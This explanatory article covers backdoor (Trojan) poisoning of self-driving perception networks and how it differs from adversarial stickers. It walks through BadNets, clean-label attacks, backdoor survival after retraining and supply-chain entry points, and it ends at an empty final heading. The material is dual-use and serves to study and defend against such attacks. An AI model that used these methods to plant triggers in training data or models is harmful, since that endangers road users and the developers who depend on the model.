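# Trojan attacks on the training of self-driving perception networks, and how they differ from adversarial examples

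## What perception networks do in a self-driving car, and two ways to attack them

A Trojan attack, or backdoor attack, puts a hidden rule into a neural network during its training. The network works normally on ordinary inputs, but when a particular pattern appears in the input, it gives a wrong output that the attacker chose in advance. These attacks are an obvious concern for self-driving cars because the cars depend on perception networks, neural networks that turn camera images and other sensor data into a description of the road, with its signs, lanes, vehicles and people.

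Adversarial examples cause similar mistakes without any tampering with the network's training. The attacker alters the network's input, for instance with a specially computed sticker on a road sign, so that the output is wrong. The two attacks are easy to confuse because both can look like a stop sign with something stuck to it.

The terms "Trojan" and "backdoor" come from older computer security. A Trojan horse is a program that looks useful but hides something harmful. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that avoids the normal checks. Most researchers treat the two words as synonyms, as does IARPA's *TrojAI*, a US intelligence research programme on detecting these attacks.

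### From sensors to steering

*SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), describes the standard design as a pipeline. Perception works out what is around the car from raw sensor data. Planning takes that result, locates the car, predicts how other road users will move and chooses a path. Control turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking commands. Each stage treats the output of the one before it as correct. So if perception labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign, nothing in the basic pipeline corrects the label, and the planner chooses a path as if there were no stop sign.

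The raw data come mainly from cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras capture flat images with colour and lettering, so sign reading depends on them. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to produce a point cloud, a set of points with x, y and z coordinates. Radar measures speed well and works in fog and heavy rain, but its resolution is much lower. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues from the robotaxi company's own record that a driverless car needs all three. Many other developers prefer cameras because they are cheap.

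Perception covers several tasks, each with a different form of output. The simplest is classification, where the network receives one image and outputs one label. In much of the early research on traffic signs, software cropped the sign out of the picture and a classifier named it. Sign recognition in cars on sale today increasingly runs an object detector over the whole camera image instead. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found evidence of camera-based sign recognition in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States.

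An object detector outputs a list of objects, each with a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) divides detectors into two families. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might contain something and then classify each region, which is relatively accurate but relatively slow. One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict class and position directly. Lane detection finds the lane markings, and segmentation assigns every pixel a class, such as road surface, kerb or sky.

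A car needs to know how far away objects are to avoid collisions, and a flat box in an image does not give that distance. 3D detection therefore places boxes around objects in three-dimensional space, using either lidar points or camera images with estimated depth.

*To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software, describes the usual arrangement as a cascade. Detection feeds tracking, which follows each object by matching boxes from one moment to the next, and tracking feeds motion prediction. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives a production-style example built around lidar. A neural network finds vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in the point cloud, seen from above. A tracking module then gives each of them a stable identity, using a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and speed from noisy measurements.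 In parallel, the system builds an occupancy grid, a map of free and blocked space that the planner uses to check for collisions.

A car with several sensors also has to combine their data. Early fusion merges raw or low-level data before the network extracts features from it. In late fusion, each sensor's network produces its own boxes, and the system then pairs the boxes that overlap enough. Late fusion can expose an error that affects only one sensor, such as a vehicle that the lidar network reports and the camera network misses. It helps much less with signs, because lidar captures little of what is printed on them.

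Some companies no longer build the chain out of separate modules. Waymo, for example, has replaced many specialised networks with a few large ones. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects, their attributes, and embeddings, which are internal numerical summaries for the next component. A decoder uses these outputs to predict other road users' behaviour and generate possible paths for the car. A pure end-to-end model goes further, turning pixels directly into steering commands. Waymo rejects that design as too hard to inspect, and runs a separate system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

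This affects how much damage one wrong label can do. Waymo's cars also use detailed maps, so a permanent stop sign that the cameras misread may still be on the map, though a temporary one at road works probably is not. A driver-assistance system without such maps has less information to correct the mistake.

### How a network learns, and who decides that it is good enough

None of these networks contains handwritten rules about what a stop sign looks like. In supervised training, engineers collect examples and attach a label, the right answer, to each. For a classifier the label is a class; for a detector it is the set of correct boxes and their classes. The network starts with more or less arbitrary internal numbers, its weights, and makes a prediction for each example. A loss function scores how far the prediction is from the label. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper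 that introduced backdoors in image classifiers, write the goal as

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\right)$$

Here the $x_i$ are the S training inputs, the $z_i$ are their labels, $F_\Theta$ is the network with weights $\Theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The goal of training is to find the weights that minimize the total loss. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. For an image of a stop sign, the loss is about 0.36 if the network gives "stop" a probability of 70%, and about 2.3 if it gives 10%. The training algorithm changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set many times.

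The labels are the algorithm's only information about the correct answers. If a label is false, the algorithm still lowers the loss by moving the network towards the false answer.

A network can also do well on its training examples and badly on new ones, so engineers hold back a validation set, labelled examples that play no part in adjusting the weights. In Gu and colleagues' description, the user accepts the network if its accuracy on the validation set reaches a target, written a*. The target may come from experience, from a simpler model that the user trained in-house, or from a contract with whoever did the training. Carmakers do much more testing before a release, including simulation and road tests, but they too measure performance on a sample of situations and compare it with a requirement. If the network has a rule about an object that is absent from the sample, that rule does not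 affect the measurement.

### One stop sign, two attacks

NIST, the US standards agency, uses a stop sign to explain backdoors on its page for the TrojAI programme. Someone adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign", to the training data of a network that learns to tell traffic signs apart. If the network is then used in a self-driving car and a person puts a sticky note on a real stop sign, the car could drive past without stopping. Gu and colleagues trained a sign-recognition network with a backdoor of this kind.

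The second attack uses the same sign but does not tamper with the network. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) trained their own sign classifiers in the normal way. They then computed a pattern of black and white stickers, arranged to resemble graffiti, to make one classifier answer "Speed Limit 45". When they put the stickers on a real stop sign, the classifier gave that answer in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car.

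In the first case, the yellow square works only because the attacker tampered with the training. A network trained on clean data may still recognize the stop sign with the square on it. In the second case, the training was clean, and the attacker had to search for a pattern that fooled the trained network. Gu and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote. They note that the sticker attack assumes an "honest network", whereas someone who plants a backdoor can choose the sticker freely and so make it less noticeable. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies backdoors as poisoning, which happens during training, and adversarial examples as evasion, which happens after deployment.

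### The vocabulary and the two main measures

The yellow square in NIST's example is a trigger, meaning a pattern, object or condition in the input that activates a backdoor. A trigger is physical if it exists in the scene and reaches the network through the car's sensors, rather than being edited into the recorded data. IARPA adds that the trigger must be rare in the normal surroundings. A backdoor that responded to something common would cause errors in ordinary use, and people would notice. Triggers don't have to involve signs. Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the Intelligence Community Tackle Malware in the Age of AI* mentions a backdoor that one of the laboratory's researchers trained into a vision network within hours. The network then classified people wearing the trigger as teddy bears.

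A poisoned sample is a training example that the attacker has tampered with to teach the network the backdoor. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned, so 300 poisoned images in a set of 100,000 give a rate of 0.3%. NIST's example is a dirty-label attack because the poisoned images have false labels. In a clean-label attack, every label looks correct to a human checker.

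*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual measures of a backdoor attack. Clean accuracy is the probability that the network labels an ordinary test input correctly. Attack success rate is the probability that it gives the attacker's chosen label to an input that contains the trigger. A backdoor is a serious problem when both are high.

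Suppose a carmaker tests a sign classifier on 2,000 ordinary sign images and it gets 1,900 right, a clean accuracy of 95%. An otherwise identical network with no backdoor gets 1,908 right, or 95.4%. The carmaker's target is 94%, so both would pass. A researcher who knows the trigger then adds it to 200 images of stop signs. The suspect network labels 186 of them "speed limit", 9 "stop" and 5 something else. The attack success rate is 186 out of 200, or 93%. The 5 other errors do not count because the attacker wanted the label "speed limit". The comparison network labels 4 of the same images "speed limit", or 2%. A reported success rate is worth comparing with this baseline, because a large enough sticker will sometimes confuse any network.

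The carmaker in this example sees only the 95% accuracy. Even if three of the 2,000 images had happened to contain the trigger and the network had got all three wrong, its accuracy would have dropped by 0.15 percentage points.

Detectors need a different measure of ordinary performance because an image may contain a dozen objects, and the detector may find some, miss others and report a few that aren't there. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a labelled box enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels sideways, share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their intersection over union is 0.67. That passes a threshold of 0.5 but fails one of 0.7.

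Precision is then the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Accepting boxes with lower confidence scores raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off for one class as the area under the precision-recall curve. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of these values over all classes, and most work on detectors uses it in place of clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the intended fault occurs, such as a missing box for a pedestrian.

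All of these measures are based on individual images, but a car takes many images of a sign as it approaches. Wang and colleagues found that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the system could detect it. If there were ten such moments, and a sticker worked nine times in ten independently at each, it would hide the sign on only about 35% of approaches. When Wang and colleagues tried published adversarial stickers on four commercial car models, 28 of 30 test combinations had no effect, and the other two worked reliably. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when stickers made for one network were tested on another. This memory of detected signs helps an attacker who wants to make a false sign appear, because the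 system only has to detect it once.

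## How training ties a trigger to a wrong answer

Poisoned samples go through training in the same way as all the other examples, and their loss counts towards the same total. Abad and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification*, split that total into a clean part and a poisoned part. With the symbols used above for ordinary training, it reads

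$$\Theta^{adv} = \arg\min_{\Theta} \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\right) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(\hat{x}_j), \hat{z}_j\right) \right]$$

The first sum covers the S clean examples and is the same as in honest training. The second covers the m poisoned examples, where $\hat{x}_j$ is an image that contains the trigger and $\hat{z}_j$ is the label the attacker gave it, for instance "speed limit" for a stop sign with a yellow square. The training algorithm has no record of which examples are poisoned.

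A few poisoned images can account for a large share of the training loss. Suppose a training set has 99,700 clean images and 300 poisoned ones, and the network has already learned to read ordinary signs but ignores the yellow square. Its loss on a clean image averages 0.1. It treats a poisoned image as a plain stop sign and gives the poisoned label, "speed limit", a probability of only 2%, for a loss of 3.9. The poisoned images, 0.3% of the data, then account for about 1,170 of a total loss of 11,140, or more than a tenth. If the network learns to give "speed limit" a probability of 90% when the square appears, their loss falls to about 32. Relying on this one simple cue removes about a tenth of the total loss, so training tends to teach the network to do it.

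In shortcut learning, a network comes to rely on a cue that is easy to detect and predicts the label well in the training data, even if the cue has nothing to do with what the label means. According to *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), earlier research suggests that backdoors work largely because of shortcut learning.

### Why one network can follow both rules

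The two sums would conflict if the same image appeared in both with different labels. This rarely happens in a dirty-label attack, because the poisoned images contain the trigger and the clean ones don't. A network can make both sums small by learning to label a stop sign correctly unless it has a yellow square on it.

Gu and colleagues explain the idea with two parallel networks. One classifies the sign, the other detects the trigger, and a final layer outputs the attacker's answer if the trigger is present. The attacker they consider cannot use this design, because the customer specifies the network's architecture and would notice an extra part. Their experiments tested whether an attacker could make a standard network do the same job by changing only its weights.

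A toy classifier shows why it can. Let s be +2 for a stop sign and −2 for a speed limit sign, and let t be 1 if there is a yellow square and 0 otherwise. The classifier computes

$$\text{score} = a \cdot s + b \cdot t$$

and answers "stop" if the score is positive. With a = 1 and b = 0 it reads every sign correctly and ignores the square. With a = 1 and b = −4 it still reads every ordinary sign correctly, because t is 0 on all of them. A stop sign with a yellow square now scores 2 − 4 = −2, so the answer is "speed limit". The clean data put no constraint on b at all.

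Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, turn this into a general theory, which they sum up as "learning two classifiers in one". They define memorization capacity as the largest number of separate groups of inputs that a type of model can label arbitrarily while still classifying all ordinary data correctly. The groups must never occur in ordinary data. In the toy classifier, signs with yellow squares are one such group. Some learning problems have a memorization capacity of zero, and Manoj and Blum prove that backdoors fail there. Their model covers two-class problems and a learner that finds the best possible fit, so it does not give the memorization capacity of a real sign detector. But a modern image network has millions of weights, and road images are a tiny part of all the images a camera could record, so such a network probably has some memorization capacity.

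Their theory also predicts that, in the settings they analyse, the number of poisoned samples an attack needs does not grow with the amount of clean data. An attack on a large dataset can therefore succeed even when only a very small fraction of the samples is poisoned.

### Why the accuracy figures look normal

Validation images come from the ordinary distribution of road scenes, so in the toy classifier they all have t = 0. Accuracy on them is therefore the same for b = 0 and b = −4, and a larger validation set of the same kind would not help. In training, wrong labels normally show up as examples that the network cannot fit, but a network with a backdoor fits the poisoned samples, as Manoj and Blum point out, so its training error is low too.

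In a real network the two rules share weights, so learning the second could disturb the first. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate the size of this effect for a single artificial neuron that separates two classes of random data, a model simple enough to solve exactly. The change in clean accuracy is proportional to the square of the poisoned share, so a share ten times smaller changes it only about a hundredth as much. This is because the poisoned samples push the boundary between the classes slightly to one side, and to a first approximation one class gains as much accuracy as the other loses.

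Seddik and Seddik also compare a model whose internal features are frozen with one that adjusts its features during training, as modern networks do. The second model turns its adjustable feature into a detector for the trigger, so at the same poisoning rate it responds to fainter triggers than the frozen model does. Safety estimates based on frozen models are therefore too optimistic. The exact result assumes that the feature lines up perfectly with the trigger. When the researchers trained all the weights together, the alignment reached 60% to 95% of its maximum.

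Experiments on larger networks are consistent with this. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) reports 65.3% accuracy on *ImageNet*, a standard collection of photographs for object recognition, whether or not the network's training included a backdoor. With the backdoor, the network labelled 99% of triggered images "hen", as intended.

### BadNets: from handwritten digits to road signs

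Gu and colleagues first attacked networks that classify handwritten digits. The trigger was a bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was dark in every ordinary image. They trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways to turn one digit into another. On ordinary images, none had an error rate more than 0.17 percentage points above the 0.5% of a network trained on clean data. On triggered images, each gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

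Another digit network learned to answer with the next digit up whenever the trigger was present, so it labeled a triggered 3 as a 4. It followed this rule more than 99% of the time. The rule is more complicated than "always answer 4" because the network still has to recognize the digit to choose the wrong answer.

They then moved to road signs, training Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, on 8,612 images from a US traffic sign dataset, with a box and a label for every sign. The detector classified signs as stop signs, speed limit signs or warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. The attacker in this scenario is the firm that trains the network for a customer, which has far more control than someone who can only slip a few images into a dataset.

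In the main version of the attack, a stop sign with the trigger was supposed to become a speed limit sign. The results, in percent, were:

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, clean | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Speed limit signs, clean | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Warning signs, clean | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average, clean | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
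| Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

The averages differ from the plain means of the three rows above them, presumably because some classes contain more signs than others. They look harmless, since the network with the yellow square loses 0.7 points and the one with the flower gains 0.2.

The damage is clearer in individual classes. Accuracy on speed limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell by 5.4 points with the yellow square and by 12 points with the bomb. A customer who compared each class's accuracy with that of a network without a backdoor might have become suspicious of the bomb version, and one who had required an average of 88% would have rejected it. But neither check would have revealed that a picture of a bomb was the cause, and a customer who has outsourced the training may not have a backdoor-free network to compare with.

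Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. That figure comes from one photograph, so it is not comparable with the success rates in the table. Still, the photograph shows that the rule could carry over to a real sticker, even though Gu and colleagues had pasted the triggers into the training images digitally, without matching the angle of the sign. Later studies tested physical triggers much more thoroughly.

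In a second version of the attack, each poisoned sample was given a wrong label chosen at random. The backdoored network got 86.4% of clean signs right, but only 1.3% of signs with a yellow square. The honest network got 90.0% of clean signs right and 82.0% of signs with the square, so the sticker by itself explains only 8 of the roughly 89 points between 90.0% and 1.3%. A network that could not read the sign and guessed among the three classes would be right about a third of the time. To be right only 1.3% of the time, the backdoored network must still recognize the sign and then avoid the correct answer, like the digit network that answers with the next number.

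### Neurons that respond to the trigger

A convolutional network like Faster R-CNN processes an image in layers. Each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output. A neuron's activation is the strength of its response. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into more complex shapes.

In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that responded specifically to the trigger. They found none in the road sign networks. Their explanation is that signs and the triggers on them appear at many sizes and angles, so the network has to build up its trigger detector over several layers.

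Gu and colleagues found the effect of this training in the last convolutional layer. For the random-target network, they calculated the difference between each neuron's average activation on clean images and its average on triggered images. They reported that three groups of neurons were active if and only if the trigger was present, and that the trigger left the activations of all the others unchanged. The averages support a slightly weaker claim, since an average can hide an occasional response to something else in the scene. Defences that prune suspicious neurons build on this finding.

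Newer image networks are often vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and let information flow between them. Single neurons are harder to interpret there. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked instead for a direction, a particular combination of many activations. They took N images, each with and without the trigger, and averaged the difference in the activations a at one layer:

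$$r = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left( a(\hat{x}_k) - a(x_k) \right)$$

They then changed the network's weights so that no layer could write along the direction r, and retested it. Across 33 transformers with backdoors, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy only fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. This is stronger evidence than a map of activations, because removing the direction removed most of the behaviour. The method failed on one dataset for attacks that blend a pattern into the whole image. The networks also did not fully recover. They gave 64.7% of triggered images their original label, well below their clean accuracy, perhaps partly because the trigger covers or distorts the image. Because calculating r requires the trigger, the method can only explain backdoors that are already known.

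According to *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning*, the network's internal representations of poisoned samples tend to form clusters well apart from those of clean samples. The paper also cites two attacks designed as counterexamples, so a defender can't count on this separation. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, measured how much information the network's internal layers carry during training and found that conspicuous triggers like those of BadNets can blend into the model more smoothly than many invisible ones.

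### What is left after retraining

Developers rarely train a network from scratch. In transfer learning, they download a network that someone else has trained and adapt it to a new task, often by keeping the convolutional layers and retraining only the last few layers. These last layers are fully connected, meaning each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer, and they use the features detected by the convolutional layers to assign a class.

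Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives this. They took their US road sign network, kept the convolutional layers, and retrained the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs, which had five classes instead of three. They did the same with an honest US network for comparison. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Swedish network built from | Clean signs | Triggered signs |
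|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| US network with a backdoor | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| US network with a strengthened backdoor | 68.3 | 45.1 |

With the ordinary backdoor, the trigger lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, compared with 2.5 points in the honest network, so the backdoor survived in a weakened form. Retraining had erased the link between the trigger and a particular wrong answer, because that link ran through the layers that Gu and colleagues replaced. The neurons that detect the trigger were in the layers they kept, and those neurons still fired when a Swedish sign had the trigger on it. The new layers had not been trained on these activations, so their answers got worse. On clean signs, the network with the backdoor was 2.2 points more accurate than the honest one, so its performance there would not have made a user suspicious.

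The abstract of the BadNets paper gives a larger figure, a 25% drop in accuracy, which comes from the last row of the table. For that variant, Gu and colleagues amplified the response of the trigger neurons in the US network before retraining it. Accuracy on triggered signs then fell to 45.1%, which is 25.1 points below the honest network on the same signs. Clean accuracy also fell noticeably this time, to 68.3%, 4.4 points below the honest network. Gu and colleagues give this second drop as 3% in their 2019 journal version, but their own table implies the larger number.

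Even the strengthened network classified almost half of the triggered signs correctly, and its errors did not all fall in a class the attacker had picked. The Swedish task was also very similar to the American one. *The Ripple Effect* (2025) uses this example to point out that research on backdoors in transfer learning usually assumes the new task resembles the old one.

Whether a backdoor survives retraining depends largely on which layers the user retrains. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier backdoor whose success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the user retrained every layer. But they also report backdoors in image classifiers that survive full retraining on clean data, with success rates of up to 97%, if the attacker has guessed the new task well enough to collect similar data.

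### Backdoors with correct labels

False labels are a weakness for the attacker because someone inspecting the data may notice them. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed that finding poisoned images can take little effort. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank by loss the 50,000 images in a training set, 100 of which were poisoned. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 poisoned ones, many with obviously wrong labels.

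In a clean-label attack, the attacker puts the trigger only into images that already belong to the target class, so the labels stay correct. If the target class is speed limit signs, the attacker adds the trigger to some of the speed limit signs in the training set. The attacker hopes the network will learn to treat the trigger as evidence of a speed limit sign, and will then classify a stop sign with the trigger as a speed limit sign.

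Adding the trigger only to correctly labelled images barely works by itself, because learning the trigger reduces the loss very little. In the dirty-label example, the network could reduce its loss by up to 3.9 on each poisoned image by learning the trigger. On a correctly labelled speed limit sign, it may already give the right answer a probability of 95% from the shape and the number alone. The loss is then 0.05, so learning the trigger can reduce it by no more than that. When Turner and colleagues restricted a standard attack to correctly labelled images, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one target class, even with 25% poisoning.

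A clean-label attack depends on poisoned images whose ordinary features are hard for the network to learn. The trigger is then easier to learn, so the network reduces its loss on those images mostly by learning the trigger. Turner and colleagues confirmed this with attacks that succeeded when the poisoned images were harder for a network to classify but still looked correctly labelled to people.

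Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, tested an attack on road-sign classification that left the training labels correct. They used 16 classes of German signs, with about 1,000 training images per class, and a small classifier that reached 98% accuracy without an attack. Their trigger was a sinusoidal signal, an almost invisible pattern of brighter and darker vertical stripes over the whole image, which they added to a fifth of the training images of one class.

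Barni and colleagues describe the aim as making the signal sufficient but not necessary for the target class. If nearly all images of a class contained the stripes, the network might learn the stripes instead of the sign, and would then fail on ordinary signs of that class. If hardly any did, the network would probably not learn them. With a proportion in between, the network outputs "50 km/h limit" both for images with the stripes and for ordinary 50 km/h signs.

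The attack partly worked. Accuracy on clean signs stayed above 95% for every class. With the stripes added at test time, the success rate ranged from 26% to 93%, depending on the target sign and the strength of the stripes, and in many cases the stripes had to be much stronger than in training. Other speed limit signs were generally the easiest to turn into a 50 km/h sign, which makes sense because they already look similar. The rates overstate the attack's general success, since they average only the seven of 15 possible classes where it worked best. Barni and colleagues estimate that an attack with correct labels has to alter about ten times the share of samples that an attack with false labels does. They added the stripes to image files, so the experiment doesn't show that a camera on a moving car would pick up such a faint pattern.

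The gap between clean-label attacks and those that use false labels has since narrowed. A 2025 survey by Abbasi and colleagues still describes clean-label attacks as typically needing elaborate optimization, or more knowledge of the model and data. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports a clean-label backdoor that is highly effective at low poisoning rates without such optimization. Among driving tasks, *Mirage* (2026) lists earlier clean-label attacks on traffic light classification and lane detection and adds one on lidar object detection, where attacks are still harder to carry out with correct labels than with false ones. Checking labels by eye does not help against any of these attacks, and Abbasi and colleagues conclude that defenders need to look for anomalies in the network's internal features or in how training progresses.

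## Where tampering can enter the making of a driving model

A carmaker rarely makes every part of a driving model itself. It may send its recordings to one company for labelling, start from a network that another company trained, and rent computers from a third. In the BadNets experiments the attacker ran the whole training and could change anything, but most people who handle a driving model can change much less.

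| Entry point | Recorded scenes | Labels | Weights or training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who puts objects by the road | Yes | No | No |
| Outside annotation firm | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Host of a public dataset | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publisher of pretrained weights | No | No | Yes, before the carmaker's own training |
| Training contractor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employee | Depends on the job | Depends on the job | Depends on the job |
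| Another vehicle that shares data | Only its own | Only its own | Only its own updates |

Labels have their own column because an attacker who cannot change them is limited to clean-label attacks, which are usually harder to carry out. NIST's taxonomy also treats control over labels as a separate capability.

### Recording and labelling

Someone can tamper with a recording without touching a computer, by putting an object where data-collection cars will film it. *Mirage*, by Ziba Parsons and Ang Li, describes an attacker who gets an inconspicuous object onto a small share of the cars that these vehicles scan. Digital safeguards don't help, because the recording is genuine. But the attacker cannot choose which footage the company keeps. The main result in *Mirage* uses a poisoning rate of 0.5%. In a training set of a million labelled frames, taken at two per second, that would be 5,000 frames,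 or about 42 minutes of footage with the object in view. This would be hard to arrange against a company that records in many cities, and easier against a small project that records in one district. The number of frames needed could be lower, since in Manoj and Blum's theory the number of poisoned samples required does not grow with the amount of clean data.

In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues suggest a more technical route, breaking into the data loggers of test vehicles. They study the controllers that steer and brake, but a logger that stores camera images would be exposed in the same way. If the car signs each file as it writes it, the company can detect later changes, but not changes made by someone who controls the logger.

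The recordings then go to annotators, who draw the boxes and lane lines. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) note in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* that developers commonly hire outside firms for this, and argue that a malicious data vendor or annotation firm could easily poison the dataset. Their attacker adds a pair of traffic cones to some images and falsifies the lane lines drawn on them.

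A vendor that sells finished data could both add the trigger, such as traffic cones, to the images and change the labels. An annotation firm would struggle to add the cones, because the carmaker can keep its original recordings and check that the images it gets back are identical. If the firm returns only labels, its staff can plant the backdoor only by mislabeling scenes where the trigger already appears.

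### Would false labels survive review?

Parsons and Li consider attacks that rely on false labels implausible. They argue that companies that buy or crowd-source labels review them to catch any that do not match the scene, and that driving companies that label their own data control the process tightly. A realistic attacker can therefore manipulate only the scene.

Han and colleagues concede part of this, writing that false annotations work only if the developer cannot inspect the training samples by hand, for instance because there are too many. So the disagreement is about how much checking developers do, which neither paper measures.

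A spot check can find some planted labels without revealing an attack. Suppose an attacker has falsified 300 labels in a set of 100,000 images, and the carmaker's staff check a random 2,000. The sample will contain about 6 of the planted labels, and the chance that it contains none is only about 0.2%. But if annotators also mislabel 1% of images by accident, the sample will contain about 20 of those errors too. Unless the staff notice that 6 of the images contain the same pair of cones, they may simply correct all 26 and leave about 294 poisoned images in the training set. Checking the images with the highest loss, as Turner and colleagues did, would probably find more of the planted labels for the same effort.

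A review stage can catch a dishonest annotator at an honest firm, but Han and colleagues assume that the firm itself may be dishonest. If that firm also reviews its own labels, the carmaker can rely only on its own checks.

The argument for the threat model in *Mirage* does not fit every attacker the model allows. The attacker may insert poisoned samples by compromising data collection or the distribution of a third-party dataset, and someone who can do that could often change the label files too. The only attacker who clearly cannot change the labels is one who just stages a scene, and Parsons and Li did not test that case. They added the trigger to existing datasets digitally and left the physical attack as an open question.

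False labels are therefore a realistic threat to a developer that buys finished datasets or leaves review to the firm that made the labels. They are much less likely to work against a company that keeps its recordings and has a separate team check the labels, so an attacker there would probably have to tamper with the scene. Reviewers also need to check the images at the size the network receives, because Han and colleagues' second attack uses images that change when software shrinks them for training. A label that is correct at full size can be wrong for the smaller image.

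### Datasets and weights from outside

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of IARPA's TrojAI programme, calls the standard AI supply chain a major vulnerability because developers rely on public data and third-party models that no single organisation can fully vet. The programme therefore concentrated on inspecting finished models, since a user who downloads a network often has no access to its training data.

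Public driving datasets such as KITTI and nuScenes each come from a single maintainer. To tamper with one, an attacker would need to access the maintainer's systems or persuade people to download an altered copy from elsewhere. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, lets users detect an altered copy.

Web-scale image collections are more exposed because many are lists of links to other people's websites. Reese and colleagues describe how the domains behind these links sometimes expire and go on sale. Whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. Cisco (2025) lists the manipulation of dataset fragments, called shards, among 22 types of supply-chain threat.

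In a 2023 paper, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large image collections for $60. In the smaller one, with about 400 million images, that is 40,000 images. They did not poison the collections themselves, so their work is good evidence that an outsider can get images into such a dataset cheaply, but it does not show that those images would leave a working backdoor in a car. This kind of data mostly reaches driving models indirectly, when a developer starts from a general-purpose image network trained on it. If a dataset's publisher listed a checksum for every image, users could discard any that had changed since then, but the checksums would not expose images that were malicious from the start.

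Someone who publishes pretrained weights controls the whole first stage of training without access to the carmaker. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of AI agents, describes this attacker as a model provider who releases a backdoored network. The backdoor may survive when the developer fine-tunes the network on clean data, as it partly did in Gu and colleagues' Swedish sign network. The publisher need not be well known. Reese and colleagues cite PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers tried to trick users into downloading a tampered language model by giving it a name similar to a legitimate one.

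Security checks on model files mostly guard against malicious code that runs when someone opens the file, not against weights that make the network misbehave. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the SafeTensors file format protects against such code but not against such weights. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, has introduced signatures and automated scanning, but adoption is limited and there is no standard integrity check across sites. A valid signature proves only who published the weights and that nobody has changed them since.

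Some newer driving models, such as video world models, have no human labels to review. A video world model learns to predict how a scene will continue, and its predictions are compared with the rest of the recording. *BadDreamer* (2026) assumes an attacker who can insert a small number of altered video sequences into the data used to fine-tune such a model, but cannot change the driving action labels or the car's software. It also assumes that the developer tests video quality and driving on ordinary scenes, but does not search for rare triggers. Comparing the training videos with the original recordings is probably the most useful check here.

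### Training, insiders and shared data

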